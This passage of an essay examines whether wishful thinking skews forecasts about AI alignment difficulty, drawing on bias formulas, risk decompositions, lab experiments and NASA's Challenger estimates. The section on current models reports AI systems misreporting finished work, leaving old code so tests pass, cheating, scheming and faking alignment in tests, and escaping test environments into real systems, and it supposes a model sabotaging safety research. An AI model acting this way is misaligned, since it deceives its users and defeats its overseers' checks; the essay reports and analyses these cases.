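The payoff is how good that state would be for the person. ψ (psi) measures how optimistic she is. It is positive for an optimist, zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. The ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 100%.

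If the only two states are "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard", the rescaling drops out of the odds. That leaves an expression for the bias factor:

bias factor = e^(ψ × (payoff if easy − payoff if hard))

Suppose ψ is 0.4 and the difference in payoff is 1 unit. The bias factor is then e^0.4, or about 1.5, and someone whose evidence supports a 20% chance that alignment is easy will believe the chance is 27%. If she has twice as much at stake, the factor is 2.2 and her estimate rises to 36%. If she has ten times as much at stake, the factor is about 55 and her estimate rises to 93%.

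That last number makes the formula hard to apply to alignment. The stakes include everyone's life, so the formula predicts that nearly everyone with a positive ψ will be almost certain that alignment is easy, and plenty of people aren't. Perhaps people's feelings grow much more slowly than what they stand to lose. Some people may also have a small or negative ψ. Or the formula may fail for stakes this large, since Mayraz tested it with a few pounds. It is probably safer to use the formula to predict the direction of a bias than its size.

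The formula also implies that wishes have more influence when people are less certain. If a forecast is a bell curve, a wish shifts its centre by:

shift = ψ × stakes × variance

The stakes here are how much the person gains for each unit of change, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two researchers both expect alignment to need ten more years of work and would gain equally from each year saved, but one has a standard deviation of two years and the other has one of six. The less certain researcher's forecast would shift nine times as far, for example by 1.8 years instead of 0.2. This fits Kunda's argument, because a person who is very unsure can defend a wider range of answers.

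Economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a different model in 2005. In their model people enjoy expecting good things, but make worse decisions if they expect too much. Their beliefs settle where a little more pleasure would no longer be worth the worse decisions. When Mayraz works out what this implies for his own experiment, he gets:

shift = η / (1 − η) × stakes × variance / cost of error

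η (eta) is the weight that a person gives to the pleasure of looking forward to something, as against what she eventually receives. Bénabou's account of denial in groups relies on a similar trade-off. The important difference from Mayraz's formula is the cost of error, which doesn't appear in his at all.

Suppose a commentator who writes about alignment and an executive who decides whether to release a model are equally unsure how hard alignment is and have an equally strong wish for it to be easy, but a mistake would be ten times as bad for the executive. Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies that her forecast will shift only a tenth as far as the commentator's. Mayraz's implies that both will shift by the same amount. If he is right, putting someone in charge of a dangerous decision won't make her wish bias her forecast any less. His experiment supported his model, since the bias didn't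 shrink when he paid people up to five times as much for accuracy.

Even Brunnermeier and Parker's model is only mildly reassuring, because the harm that matters in it is the harm to the person who holds the belief. An engineer's private opinion about alignment may have almost no effect on what her company builds, so being wrong does her very little additional harm, even though it could be fatal if everyone at the company were wrong together. Herd makes the related point that when a belief doesn't affect a person's daily life, sharing her friends' view is often more useful to her than being right.

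### Small biases in a long argument

Many risk estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, and a wish can affect the estimate for every step. In one of the best known, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns of the table below show what happens if a bias multiplies or divides the odds of every step by 1.5.

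| Step | Carlsmith | Odds × 1.5 | Odds ÷ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become able to build advanced AI agents that plan, at an affordable cost | 65% | 74% | 55% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 50% | 31% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 74% | 55% |
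| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 50% | 31% |
| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **11%** | **2%** |

The final forecasts of a reader with the gloomy bias and a reader with the hopeful one would differ by a factor of more than five, even though no single estimate in the table is more than ten percentage points from Carlsmith's. Someone checking the estimates one at a time would probably accept them all.

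The effect has limits. Six factors of 1.5 multiply to 11.4, but the odds of the final answer rise only by a factor of 2.3. A step that was already likely can't become much more likely, as the last row shows. Also, only the third step is directly about how hard alignment is. If a wish about alignment difficulty affected only that step, the total would be 6.4% or 4.0% instead of 11% or 2%.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%, according to Herd. That change is nearly as big as the one in the gloomy column, but new evidence could explain it.

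In a 2022 post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI listed three things that have to go right. The state of the world has to allow people to use AI to make things good. The technical problem has to be solved well enough that good people could use AI that way. And the organisations that have the AI have to work well enough internally to do it. He argued that failing at any one of these is enough for disaster, and he put the chance of disaster above 90%.

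Framing alone can produce a gap about as large as the one between 5% and over 90%. A newcomer who knows nothing about the subject might answer 50% to every question. If she uses Carlsmith's six steps, she gets 0.5 to the sixth power, or a 1.6% chance of disaster. If she then uses Soares's three conditions, without having learned anything new, she gets a 12.5% chance of success and therefore an 87.5% chance of disaster.

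Carlsmith and Soares each gave reasons for their estimates rather than answering 50% to everything. The two methods would have to agree if the probabilities were correct and nothing were left out. But Carlsmith's total risk of catastrophe will be too low if there are routes to catastrophe that skip one of his steps, and Soares's will be too high if people could survive without meeting one of his conditions. Herd says he can make both framings agree with his own estimate, but that it takes work, and that simply accepting either one would push him most of the way to its author's conclusion.

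The framing also changes how much a later bias matters. Suppose each of Soares's conditions has a 45% chance of being met, so disaster is 91% likely. A hopeful bias that multiplies the odds of every condition by 1.5 lowers the chance of disaster only to 83%. The reader still expects disaster, and may feel she has been generous to the optimists.

A person might choose a framing because she likes the conclusion it leads to, or because she already thinks that disaster, or safety, is the default outcome. The second reason is a prior belief, which could be well founded.

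### Adding the stages together

Herd has tried to estimate the combined effect of all this. In a 2026 table, he takes four imaginary kinds of thinker, assigns each a bias factor for every stage, and multiplies the factors. He includes every stage twice because people also rely on others, who have their own biases and whom they trust partly for agreeing with them. The version below combines the four factors that come from other people into one column.

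| | Framing | Selecting evidence | Judging it | Remembering it | Other people's biases | Total | Adjusted total | A fair 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about reading | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 63.5 | 44.7 | 97% |

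Herd adjusts for biases that don't all push the same way by keeping 70% of the amount by which each total exceeds 1. He calls the 70% a guess. The thinker who is careful about reading is his caricature of an average scientist, who reads both sides but is attached to a favourite framing. Herd doesn't claim to be the very careful thinker himself.

If these numbers were roughly right, even a fairly conscientious alignment researcher would turn a fair 50% into about 70%. But few of the entries come from measurements. Herd calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess". The factors for other people's biases rest mainly on his assumption that those biases are about as large as a person's own. For the very careful thinker, he used about a third of the typical effects. In the "typical" row, studies support only the factors for selecting, judging and remembering. If those three were the only biases,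 his adjustment would turn a fair 50% into 66% instead of 86%.

The entries that do come from studies have bigger problems. When a hopeful reader rates an audit as 12% more convincing than she should, Herd enters a bias factor of 1.12. But a rating on a seven-point scale isn't a Bayes factor. Suppose the audit should double her odds, and "12% more convincing" means that it affects her as much as 1.12 such audits would. She will then multiply her odds by 2.17 instead of 2, which is a bias factor of only 1.09. If the audit should have multiplied her odds by 10, the same slant would give a bias factor of 1.32. She'll also see more than one audit, and after ten hopeful results that should each double her odds, the bias factor would be 2.3.

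The reading figure has the same problem. Someone who reads two friendly articles for every hostile one doesn't necessarily double her odds. Suppose each article should move her odds up or down by a factor of 1.2. If she reads four friendly articles and two hostile ones, the imbalance multiplies her odds by 1.44, and if she reads twenty and ten, it multiplies them by 6.2. If she allows for the imbalance in her reading, the factor could be 1. Herd is unsure how selection works for experts, who usually know the main arguments already and choose only which ones to take seriously.

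Some of the factors probably overlap as well. The students in Taber and Lodge's study judged arguments harshly partly because they were remembering objections to them, so separate factors for judging and remembering may count some of the same bias twice. The total could also be too low, because Herd leaves out the effect of people treating each other's forecasts as evidence. If Alice adopts Bob's estimate and Carol then updates on both of theirs, Carol has counted Bob's twice. Herd thinks this could matter more for non-experts than everything in the table.

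He also compares his totals with American politics, where Republicans and Democrats are 57 percentage points apart on whether the 2020 election was stolen. This suggests that the combined effect of all these processes can be enormous. But the two groups get their news from different places, and we can't tell from the gap how much any stage contributed, let alone how much came from wishes.

The table is mostly about confirmation bias. An optimist who wants to be right has a wish and an existing belief that push the same way, but a pessimist who wants to live has a wish that pushes against her belief, so some of the factors could cancel out. Herd says he stands by only the claim that biases compound in complex reasoning. That seems right, and Carlsmith's six steps show how it can happen. The 69% and 86% figures are not suitable for correcting an actual forecast.

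### Current models, read two ways

Unbiased people can disagree at every one of these stages. In November 2025 Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned". He imagined what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew much more and had reflected much more. He thought the choice between their extrapolated values would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude's.

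Ryan Greenblatt reached nearly the opposite verdict in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He complains that models are dishonest in ordinary ways: they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He once had a model set up some new computers with an existing script, and it reported that the job was done even though the script had failed with error messages. Another time he asked a model to rewrite a program to work differently. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It didn't mention this when he asked how the program now worked, and admitted it only when he asked outright whether it had done the rewrite. On some kinds of very difficult tasks, he has seen Claude Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

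Their evidence only partly overlaps. Greenblatt relies mainly on his own work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Hubinger wrote before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But both know about Anthropic's published tests, in which models cheated, schemed and pretended to be aligned. Hubinger mentions several of these failures in the same essay where he calls the models well aligned.

Hubinger and Greenblatt disagree partly about framing. Hubinger mostly asks what a model values and whether those values could lead to catastrophe, while Greenblatt asks whether the model is really trying to do the job he gave it. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other, and Greenblatt says he doesn't think current models have coherent bad goals. If alignment means getting a system to pursue what its users intend, his examples are evidence of misalignment, at least where the model could have done better.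 He often isn't sure whether it could, because a model that skips the hardest part of a task may be cutting corners or may not understand what he wanted.

Greenblatt and Anthropic also draw on different samples of behaviour. Greenblatt gives models long, difficult tasks to do alone, with results that are hard to check. He accepts that this is unusual and probably makes the problems more common. Anthropic relies heavily on automated audits, which Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*. One AI agent tries to lure the model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and a separate model judges the response. Leike considers this the best overall measure available, though very imperfect.

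Greenblatt thinks that companies have improved the behaviour they measure more than the behaviour they don't. He suggests that commercial incentives might also make Anthropic's published descriptions too favourable, but says that his unusual way of using the models explains part of the gap between those descriptions and his own experience. Two people could honestly form different impressions of the models if one mostly read audit results and the other mostly finished work that an agent had claimed was done.

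Hubinger has the kinder view of current models, but he isn't much more hopeful than Greenblatt about future ones. He doesn't count success with today's models as much evidence about the hard part of alignment, and in September 2026 he said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he complains about will be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that it will be almost entirely gone. He expects it to last longer on questions where human experts disagree about what a good answer is. Transformer reported that both men regard systems much more capable than people as the untested part.

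Other readers of Hubinger's essay disagreed with him from both sides. Garriga-Alonso replied that current models are evidence about the hard part too. He argued that if today's model is aligned, it can help supervise a slightly smarter one, which can supervise the next, and he cited an experiment in which people with AI help successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. Hubinger answered that this is the main hope and might well work, but he worries that if progress is exponential, each model will be further ahead of its supervisor than the last. A misaligned model might also sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, without needing to take over the world on its own.

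Yudkowsky objected to the comparison between Claude and a median human. When asked how far Claude 3 Opus had come towards having values that would turn out as well as a person's, he answered, "Not more than one millionth." He thinks a model can behave like a kind person without having anything inside it that would still want what kind people want once it had many more options. Hubinger replied that the answer depends heavily on how a model's values are extrapolated. He counts it in a model's favour if it would defer to what humans want on reflection, as he expects Claude would. Another commenter asked whether, by this standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better.

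The incidents of 2026 allow the same range of interpretations. Eastern Eye reports that in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken out of outside companies' test environments three times and gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic said it had deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and that mistakes in setting up the environments had contributed. An optimist can reasonably conclude that people made fixable errors in the tests. A pessimist can reasonably reply that developers will make errors with more capable models too, and that these cases show how a model may behave when they do.

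## Do wishes shift forecasts in controlled experiments?

Since 1951, psychologists have tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of evidence by assigning people an outcome to want, usually by offering a few dollars if it happens, and then asking them for a forecast. The stakes are small and people often learn the result within the hour, so nobody in these studies feels what a researcher might feel about human extinction. But the experiments can show whether a wish alone can shift a forecast, and the answer depends heavily on what the experimenter asks.

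### Two researchers who struggled to find an effect

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1993), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran a series of experiments to detect wishful thinking and found almost none. In the first four, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

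The next two experiments used short stories about contests, such as two firms bidding for a contract. The researchers made one firm more appealing in ways that had no bearing on its chances. Readers wanted that firm to win but didn't think it was more likely to. Wishes had a slight effect only when the researchers promised readers a prize if a particular contestant won. Finally, the researchers asked people how likely the Dow Jones share index was to move by more than 20 points in a week. Some people would win a prize if it did and others if it didn't, but the first group thought a big move was no more likely than the second group did.

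The same two researchers and a colleague later tried again with football, where fans are known for wishful thinking. Around the 2002 and 2006 World Cups, they promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. This time, people rated a team's chances higher if they would be paid for its win than if they would be paid for its opponent's. But when the researchers offered no money and simply told people that one team was "of special interest", the estimates shifted by about the same amount.

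Money can change a forecast just by drawing attention to one outcome. Thinking about AI catastrophe for a living could have the same effect, whatever the person hopes will happen. Experiments that pay people to want an outcome need a way to rule out this effect of attention, and some of the later experiments include one.

### Predicting an outcome and estimating its probability

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments that manipulated what people wanted and then asked them to forecast something they couldn't control. The review found only 17 reports, and most of the positive results came from one kind of task.

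That task goes back to a 1951 study by Marks. She told children what proportion of a pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. When only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was smaller when Irwin repeated the study with undergraduates, who predicted the marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

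Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 groups of adults, 841 people, who had made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. Wanting an outcome rather than fearing it multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If 40% of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 60% would predict that card if they wanted it.

The effect of wishes on forecasts disappeared when researchers asked people how likely the outcome was. Across nine groups with 286 people, the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. In about half of the individual results, people were slightly less optimistic about the outcomes they wanted.

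For more realistic events, mostly contests between people, the pooled effect on probabilities was small (0.20), but it came from only five experiments, whose results varied a lot. The largest effect came from one of two experiments by Price, who split people into arbitrary teams for a game of darts. In both experiments, people rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. If a neutral observer would say 50%, a 10-point gap means one side says 55% and the other 45%, a bias factor of about 1.2 for each side.

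There are a few possible reasons why wishes shift predictions more than probability estimates. If four cards in ten are marked, someone asked for the probability of drawing a marked card can say 40%, but someone asked to predict the next card can't copy the answer from the question. If five are marked and five are not, both predictions are equally good, so people lose no accuracy by predicting the card they want. Krizan and Windschitl also suspect that people take more care when asked for a number because they treat the question as a maths test.

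### Biased guessing

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) considered four explanations for the results of the card experiments. In earlier studies the experimenter knew which cards would pay, and might have hinted at an answer without meaning to. A wish might change how people see the evidence, so that four cards in ten looks like a lot. It might instead lower the standard for saying yes, so that people predict a card with a 40% chance if they want it but not if they fear it. Or people might judge the odds correctly and lean towards what they want only when they feel they are guessing. The researchers favoured this last explanation, which they called biased guessing.

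They tested it by changing the task. A computer showed the stakes only to the student, so the experimenter couldn't give hints. In each round, one option, chosen in advance, would earn the student $1, cost her $1, or do nothing, regardless of her prediction. The other option was always worth nothing. Students also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction in the first four tasks below, and for having the slider on the correct side in the slider task.

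| Task | Students | Option earns $1 | Option does nothing | Option costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which card the experimenter will draw | 15 | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer trivia questions with some clues to go on | 39 | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Answer almost impossible trivia questions | 30 | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Say which card the experimenter has already drawn | 46, shared with the next row | 72.3% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
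| Show how likely each card is on a slider | | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The first four rows give the share of rounds in which students chose the option. The last row gives the average probability.

A typical trivia question was whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Most students had some reason to favour one answer, and a dollar made little difference to what they said. They were more likely to choose the answer linked to the money on questions that hardly anyone can answer, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp.

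These experiments also help with the World Cup problem. Students chose a card less often when it cost them a dollar than when it was worthless. If attention alone were responsible, they should have chosen it more often, because a card that costs a dollar stands out just as much as one that earns a dollar.

In a final experiment, 44 students answered twice about each card, once with a "statistical assessment" and once with a "hunch or intuition". The researchers told them the two answers could differ, but not in which direction. The assessments showed no sign of wishful thinking. The hunches leaned towards cards that would earn the students a dollar, though less than outright predictions did. They didn't lean away from cards that would cost the students a dollar.

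These experiments are small, and their support for biased guessing isn't conclusive. The effect was clear on the impossible trivia questions and not on the ordinary ones, but that difference could have been due to chance. The slider results also came close to showing a real effect, with a bias factor of about 1.1 for a $1 prize. A larger sample might have shown whether wishes have no effect on probability estimates in card games or just a smaller one.

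A p(doom) estimate may be a hunch rather than an assessment, even when it is given as a number. In card experiments, wishes have little effect on numerical probabilities, but a researcher who says "20%" in an interview may have got the number by asking herself how worried she feels. Windschitl and colleagues found that students' hunches were biased even when they expressed them on a scale.

### When people have to judge the evidence themselves

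In the card experiments, people know the exact odds. Alignment researchers don't, so experiments in which people interpret unclear evidence are closer to their situation.

Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. He left out students of business, finance and economics. Half the students played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and half played bakers, who earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 difference in the wheat price changed a student's payment by £1. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

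The farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than the bakers did. Possible prices ran from £4,000 to £16,000, so the gap was just under 4% of the range. A student's role accounted for only about 2% of the variation in predictions for the same chart. The wish did shift predictions, but it would have been hard to guess a student's role from a single prediction.

Mayraz may have slightly underestimated the effect, because a cautious farmer might deliberately predict a low price so that she would at least collect the bonus if her wheat sold badly. Thirteen students admitted to skewing their answers, and he excluded them from the main result. Including them lowers the gap to £390. He also assigned roles to whole sessions, and there were only 12 sessions, so a chance difference between them could have affected the result.

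The gap was £635 on the six charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the other six. It was also larger among students who were more confident overall (£628, against £276 for the less confident), though the evidence for that difference is weaker. These findings are compatible, because wishes can sway everyone more when a chart is unclear, and some people may be both too sure of themselves and too hopeful. A forecaster who sounds sure may therefore still be biased.

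Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, used fear instead of hope. In their first experiment, they flashed a striped pattern on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, there was a one-in-three chance of an electric shock in the next eight seconds. The researchers had set the shock to a level that each person rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Participants' answers didn't affect the shock, so they had every reason to report what they saw.

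They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe, but only 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. The researchers then replaced the shock with a loss of money and tried other tasks:

| Task | People | Threat | Pay for a right answer | Drop in accuracy when the truth was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one pattern | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4 points |
| Tilt of one pattern | 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | 10p or £8 | 17 points |
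| Overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | Losing £1 | 5p or £10 | 4 points |
| Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | 409 | Losing £1 | 5p or £10 | 8.5 points |

Under threat, average accuracy across all participants fell from 78.0% to 69.7%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of participants' advantage over guessing. The drop was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and too small to distinguish from chance for the others.

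Attention probably doesn't explain this result either. A pattern that might lead to a painful shock presumably stands out more than a harmless one, yet people reported it less often.

In the shock experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, and their pay depended on how accurate these ratings were. The ratings were about as biased as the answers. This is the best reason to doubt that giving a probability protects people from wishful thinking, because participants had to work out the probability from a vague impression, as someone estimating p(doom) does, whereas people in the card studies could copy the odds from the deck.

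The evidence is still mixed. Engelmann and colleagues note that Coutts (2019) found over-optimism in only one of three tasks, and that Barron (2021) found people didn't update more strongly on good news about winning money than on bad news. The Engelmann experiments are also about what people saw, which isn't quite the same as a forecast.

### Paying people to be accurate

Encouraging accuracy did not clearly reduce wishful thinking in the experiments that Krizan and Windschitl pooled. For yes-or-no predictions, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.31 when researchers did nothing to encourage accuracy, and by 2.09 when they paid for it or stressed it in the instructions. With so few studies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

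Mayraz varied the maximum bonus in his experiment. The gap between farmers' and bakers' forecasts was £298 with a maximum bonus of £1, £569 with £2, and £645 with £5. The increase may have been chance, but Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies that the gap should have shrunk to a fifth of its size as the maximum rose from £1 to £5.

Engelmann and colleagues raised the pay up to 200-fold. People said they concentrated harder, and they took longer to answer, so they cared about the money. But in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less wishful, because concentrating harder doesn't help once the pattern has disappeared.

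The dot task gave participants 40 seconds, enough time to count the dots, so that effort would help. Higher pay raised accuracy by about 1.6 points overall, without clearly reducing the bias. But about 40% of participants counted more often when the pay was higher, and they became both more accurate and less wishful. This is weaker evidence than the main result because participants weren't randomly assigned to count more. Still, pay seems to reduce wishful thinking when people can use the extra effort to get better evidence.

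Some questions about AI are like the dot task. If a company offered an employee a large bonus for accurately forecasting how often its current model cheats on a set of programming tasks, she could run a sample of the tasks and count how often it cheated. If the bonus were instead for forecasting whether a system far smarter than people would stay honest, she could think for longer, but mostly about the same evidence.

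### When wanting something makes it seem less likely

A wish can also make people more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl put students in teams of two and told them that their teammate would face a member of the other team in a trivia contest. They would earn more, up to $8, if their teammate won. Students estimated the chance that their teammate would win each of 20 categories. They overestimated their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and underestimated them in hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, they rated their teammate no more likely to win than the opponent.

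This was probably because they thought mainly about the person they wanted to win. They noticed that their teammate knew little about baroque music, but forgot that the opponent probably knew just as little.

People who hope that safety researchers will win a race against the developers of dangerous AI could make the same mistake. They might think a lot about the obstacles to alignment and very little about the obstacles to building a dangerous system. If so, caring about the outcome would make them more pessimistic about the race. Someone who thought alignment was easy would instead be too optimistic.

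Fear of disappointment can also make people more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl mention an experiment by Slovic in which some people consistently overestimated the chance of a result that would pay them, while others consistently underestimated it. The pessimism was especially visible when Slovic paid for accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues likewise found stable differences between individuals, some of whom leaned towards the answer they feared. People who said they tend to expect the worst to avoid disappointment were less wishful than others.

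Even if nearly everyone wants alignment to be easy, that wish won't push every forecast towards "easy". Biases in opposite directions could offset each other in a group average.

### From laboratory tasks to alignment

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people recruited online, and they had wanted the outcome for only a few minutes. None of the experiments asked alignment researchers for long-range forecasts, so applying the results to alignment means asking which features of the tasks made the effect larger or smaller.

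Weak evidence made wishful bias larger in the experiments with wheat charts, flashed patterns and trivia questions. In an experiment by Klein, people would win $15 if a particular one of two contestants won a ten-round game of estimating dots. People who had seen no rounds showed no bias, but those who learned that a contestant had won the first round used this to support the result they wanted. That is uncomfortably close to treating the good behaviour of today's models as a sign of how models with much greater capabilities will behave.

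This result doesn't fit well with biased guessing, which predicts the most bias when people have no evidence. The type of question might explain the difference. Klein asked for probabilities, and people may need at least a little evidence before they can raise a number they have to defend, but none if they are only guessing.

Forecasts about superintelligent systems get little or no feedback, which probably makes the effect of wishes larger too. Krizan and Windschitl think people restrain their wishful thinking when they know an outcome will soon prove them right or wrong. They think this is why wishes distort forecasts less reliably than they distort other judgments, such as whether an argument is convincing.

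The experiments give only weak evidence that higher stakes make people more wishful. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people's reported anxiety rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Mayraz found about half as much bias when he halved the stakes, but he ran only two sessions at the lower stakes and couldn't rule out that there was no difference. Nobody has tested stakes anywhere near those of a fatal disaster, so the results can't safely be extrapolated to human extinction. Engelmann and colleagues also found no link between how wishful people were in the experiments and how much they worried about climate change, so a person's bias about a small loss may be a poor guide to her attitude to a global risk.

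Asking for probabilities might reduce the effect of wishes, but this is less reassuring for alignment than for cards, because nobody can calculate the right probability for alignment as they can for drawing a card. Much of the public argument about alignment also isn't expressed in probabilities. The title of Garriga-Alonso's essay, "Alignment will happen by default", is more definite than the essay. If the card experiments are a guide, a wish is more likely to affect the flat statement than the qualified one. The same applies to a pessimist who says that AI will kill everyone when she means that it probably will.

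In the laboratory studies that asked for probabilities, the biases are modest. Multiplying the odds by 1.2, as in the darts game, would turn a 20% forecast into 23%. Two people with opposite biases of that size would differ by a factor of about 1.5 in odds. Carlsmith's original 5% risk of catastrophe and Soares's figure of over 90% differ by a factor of at least 170, so it would take around 13 such differences, multiplied together, to produce the gap. A long argument could involve several, and real motives may be much stronger than loyalty to a darts team. But these experiments don't support the claim that wishes explain most of the disagreement.

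A person's actions may be a poor guide to what she believes. In one card experiment, 62% of participants bet more on cards they wanted than on cards they didn't, and only 22.5% did the reverse. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people may simply dislike betting against themselves, which can look like wishful thinking. An engineer might keep all her shares in an AI company out of the same reluctance. If her friends take her decision as a sign that she has seen good evidence about alignment, they could become more hopeful even though the decision didn't reflect her beliefs.

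The experiments mostly test outcome motives, the kind involved in hoping that alignment is easy. Researchers can easily give someone a reason to want a red bead, but it is much harder to give her a public record of predicting red beads, or friends who would be upset if she changed her mind. The results therefore provide little evidence about how strongly a wish to have been right affects a forecast, whether the person has spent years predicting disaster or promising that everything will be fine.

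## Have experts with a stake misjudged the risks of other technologies?

Engineers and scientists who assess a technology they also work on may have spent decades wanting it to succeed, so they are a closer match for alignment researchers than the people in those experiments, who had wanted an outcome for a few minutes. But they weren't randomly assigned to their employers, so a company's scientists may differ from a university's in many ways besides what they hope is true. When experts disagree, it is also often impossible to tell who was wrong because people never find out how large the risk was, though the Space Shuttle is an exception.

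### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

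Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and NASA already had a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of such rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature design. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces how the official numbers became lower. NASA wanted to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft, and was required to estimate the risk. The first contractor found that similar rockets had failed between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. The committee overseeing the contract decided that this record included too many old motors, and assumed 1 in 1,000 instead, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A second contractor called these figures arbitrary and went back to about 1 in 100. NASA's own 1985 analysis then put the risk of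 a break in the rocket's casing or joints, much like the failure that destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

Even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended 1 in 100,000 to a congressional committee. He said it came from engineering judgment, and added that it "is our design objective". He was using the target as the estimate. (The official figure also varies between accounts. Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who gave the estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000.)

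The managers may not have believed their own numbers. In the early 1970s the president, Congress and the budget office doubted the shuttle was worth the money, so NASA had to present it as safe and routine. Feynman left open whether the managers exaggerated "for internal or external consumption". If they privately thought the risk was 1 in 100, they were misleading other people rather than themselves.

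The internal reviews are better evidence of self-deception. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a third of the radius of one of the rubber rings that sealed the rocket joints. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. But the designers never meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The reviewers of the main engines similarly stopped treating a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a completely broken one, so by their standard no engine had yet failed.

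Managers and engineers also knew different things, and Feynman's figures for the main engines show how hard it is to separate knowledge from motive:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per flight that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

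Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they also had the most reason to be proud of them. Their estimate of the chance of failure was less than a thirtieth of the estimate from Marshall's engineers. The independent engineer had the least at stake and gave the highest estimate, but he was only one person.

NASA's managers also had a more innocent reason to distrust high estimates of risk. During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back. General Electric put it at under 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number would do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and he ended the work. Apollo then landed on six of its seven attempts and brought all seven crews home. Managers who remembered this could sincerely think that numerical risk estimates were too gloomy. They had generalised from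 one bad forecast, a mistake people can also make about technologies they have no stake in.

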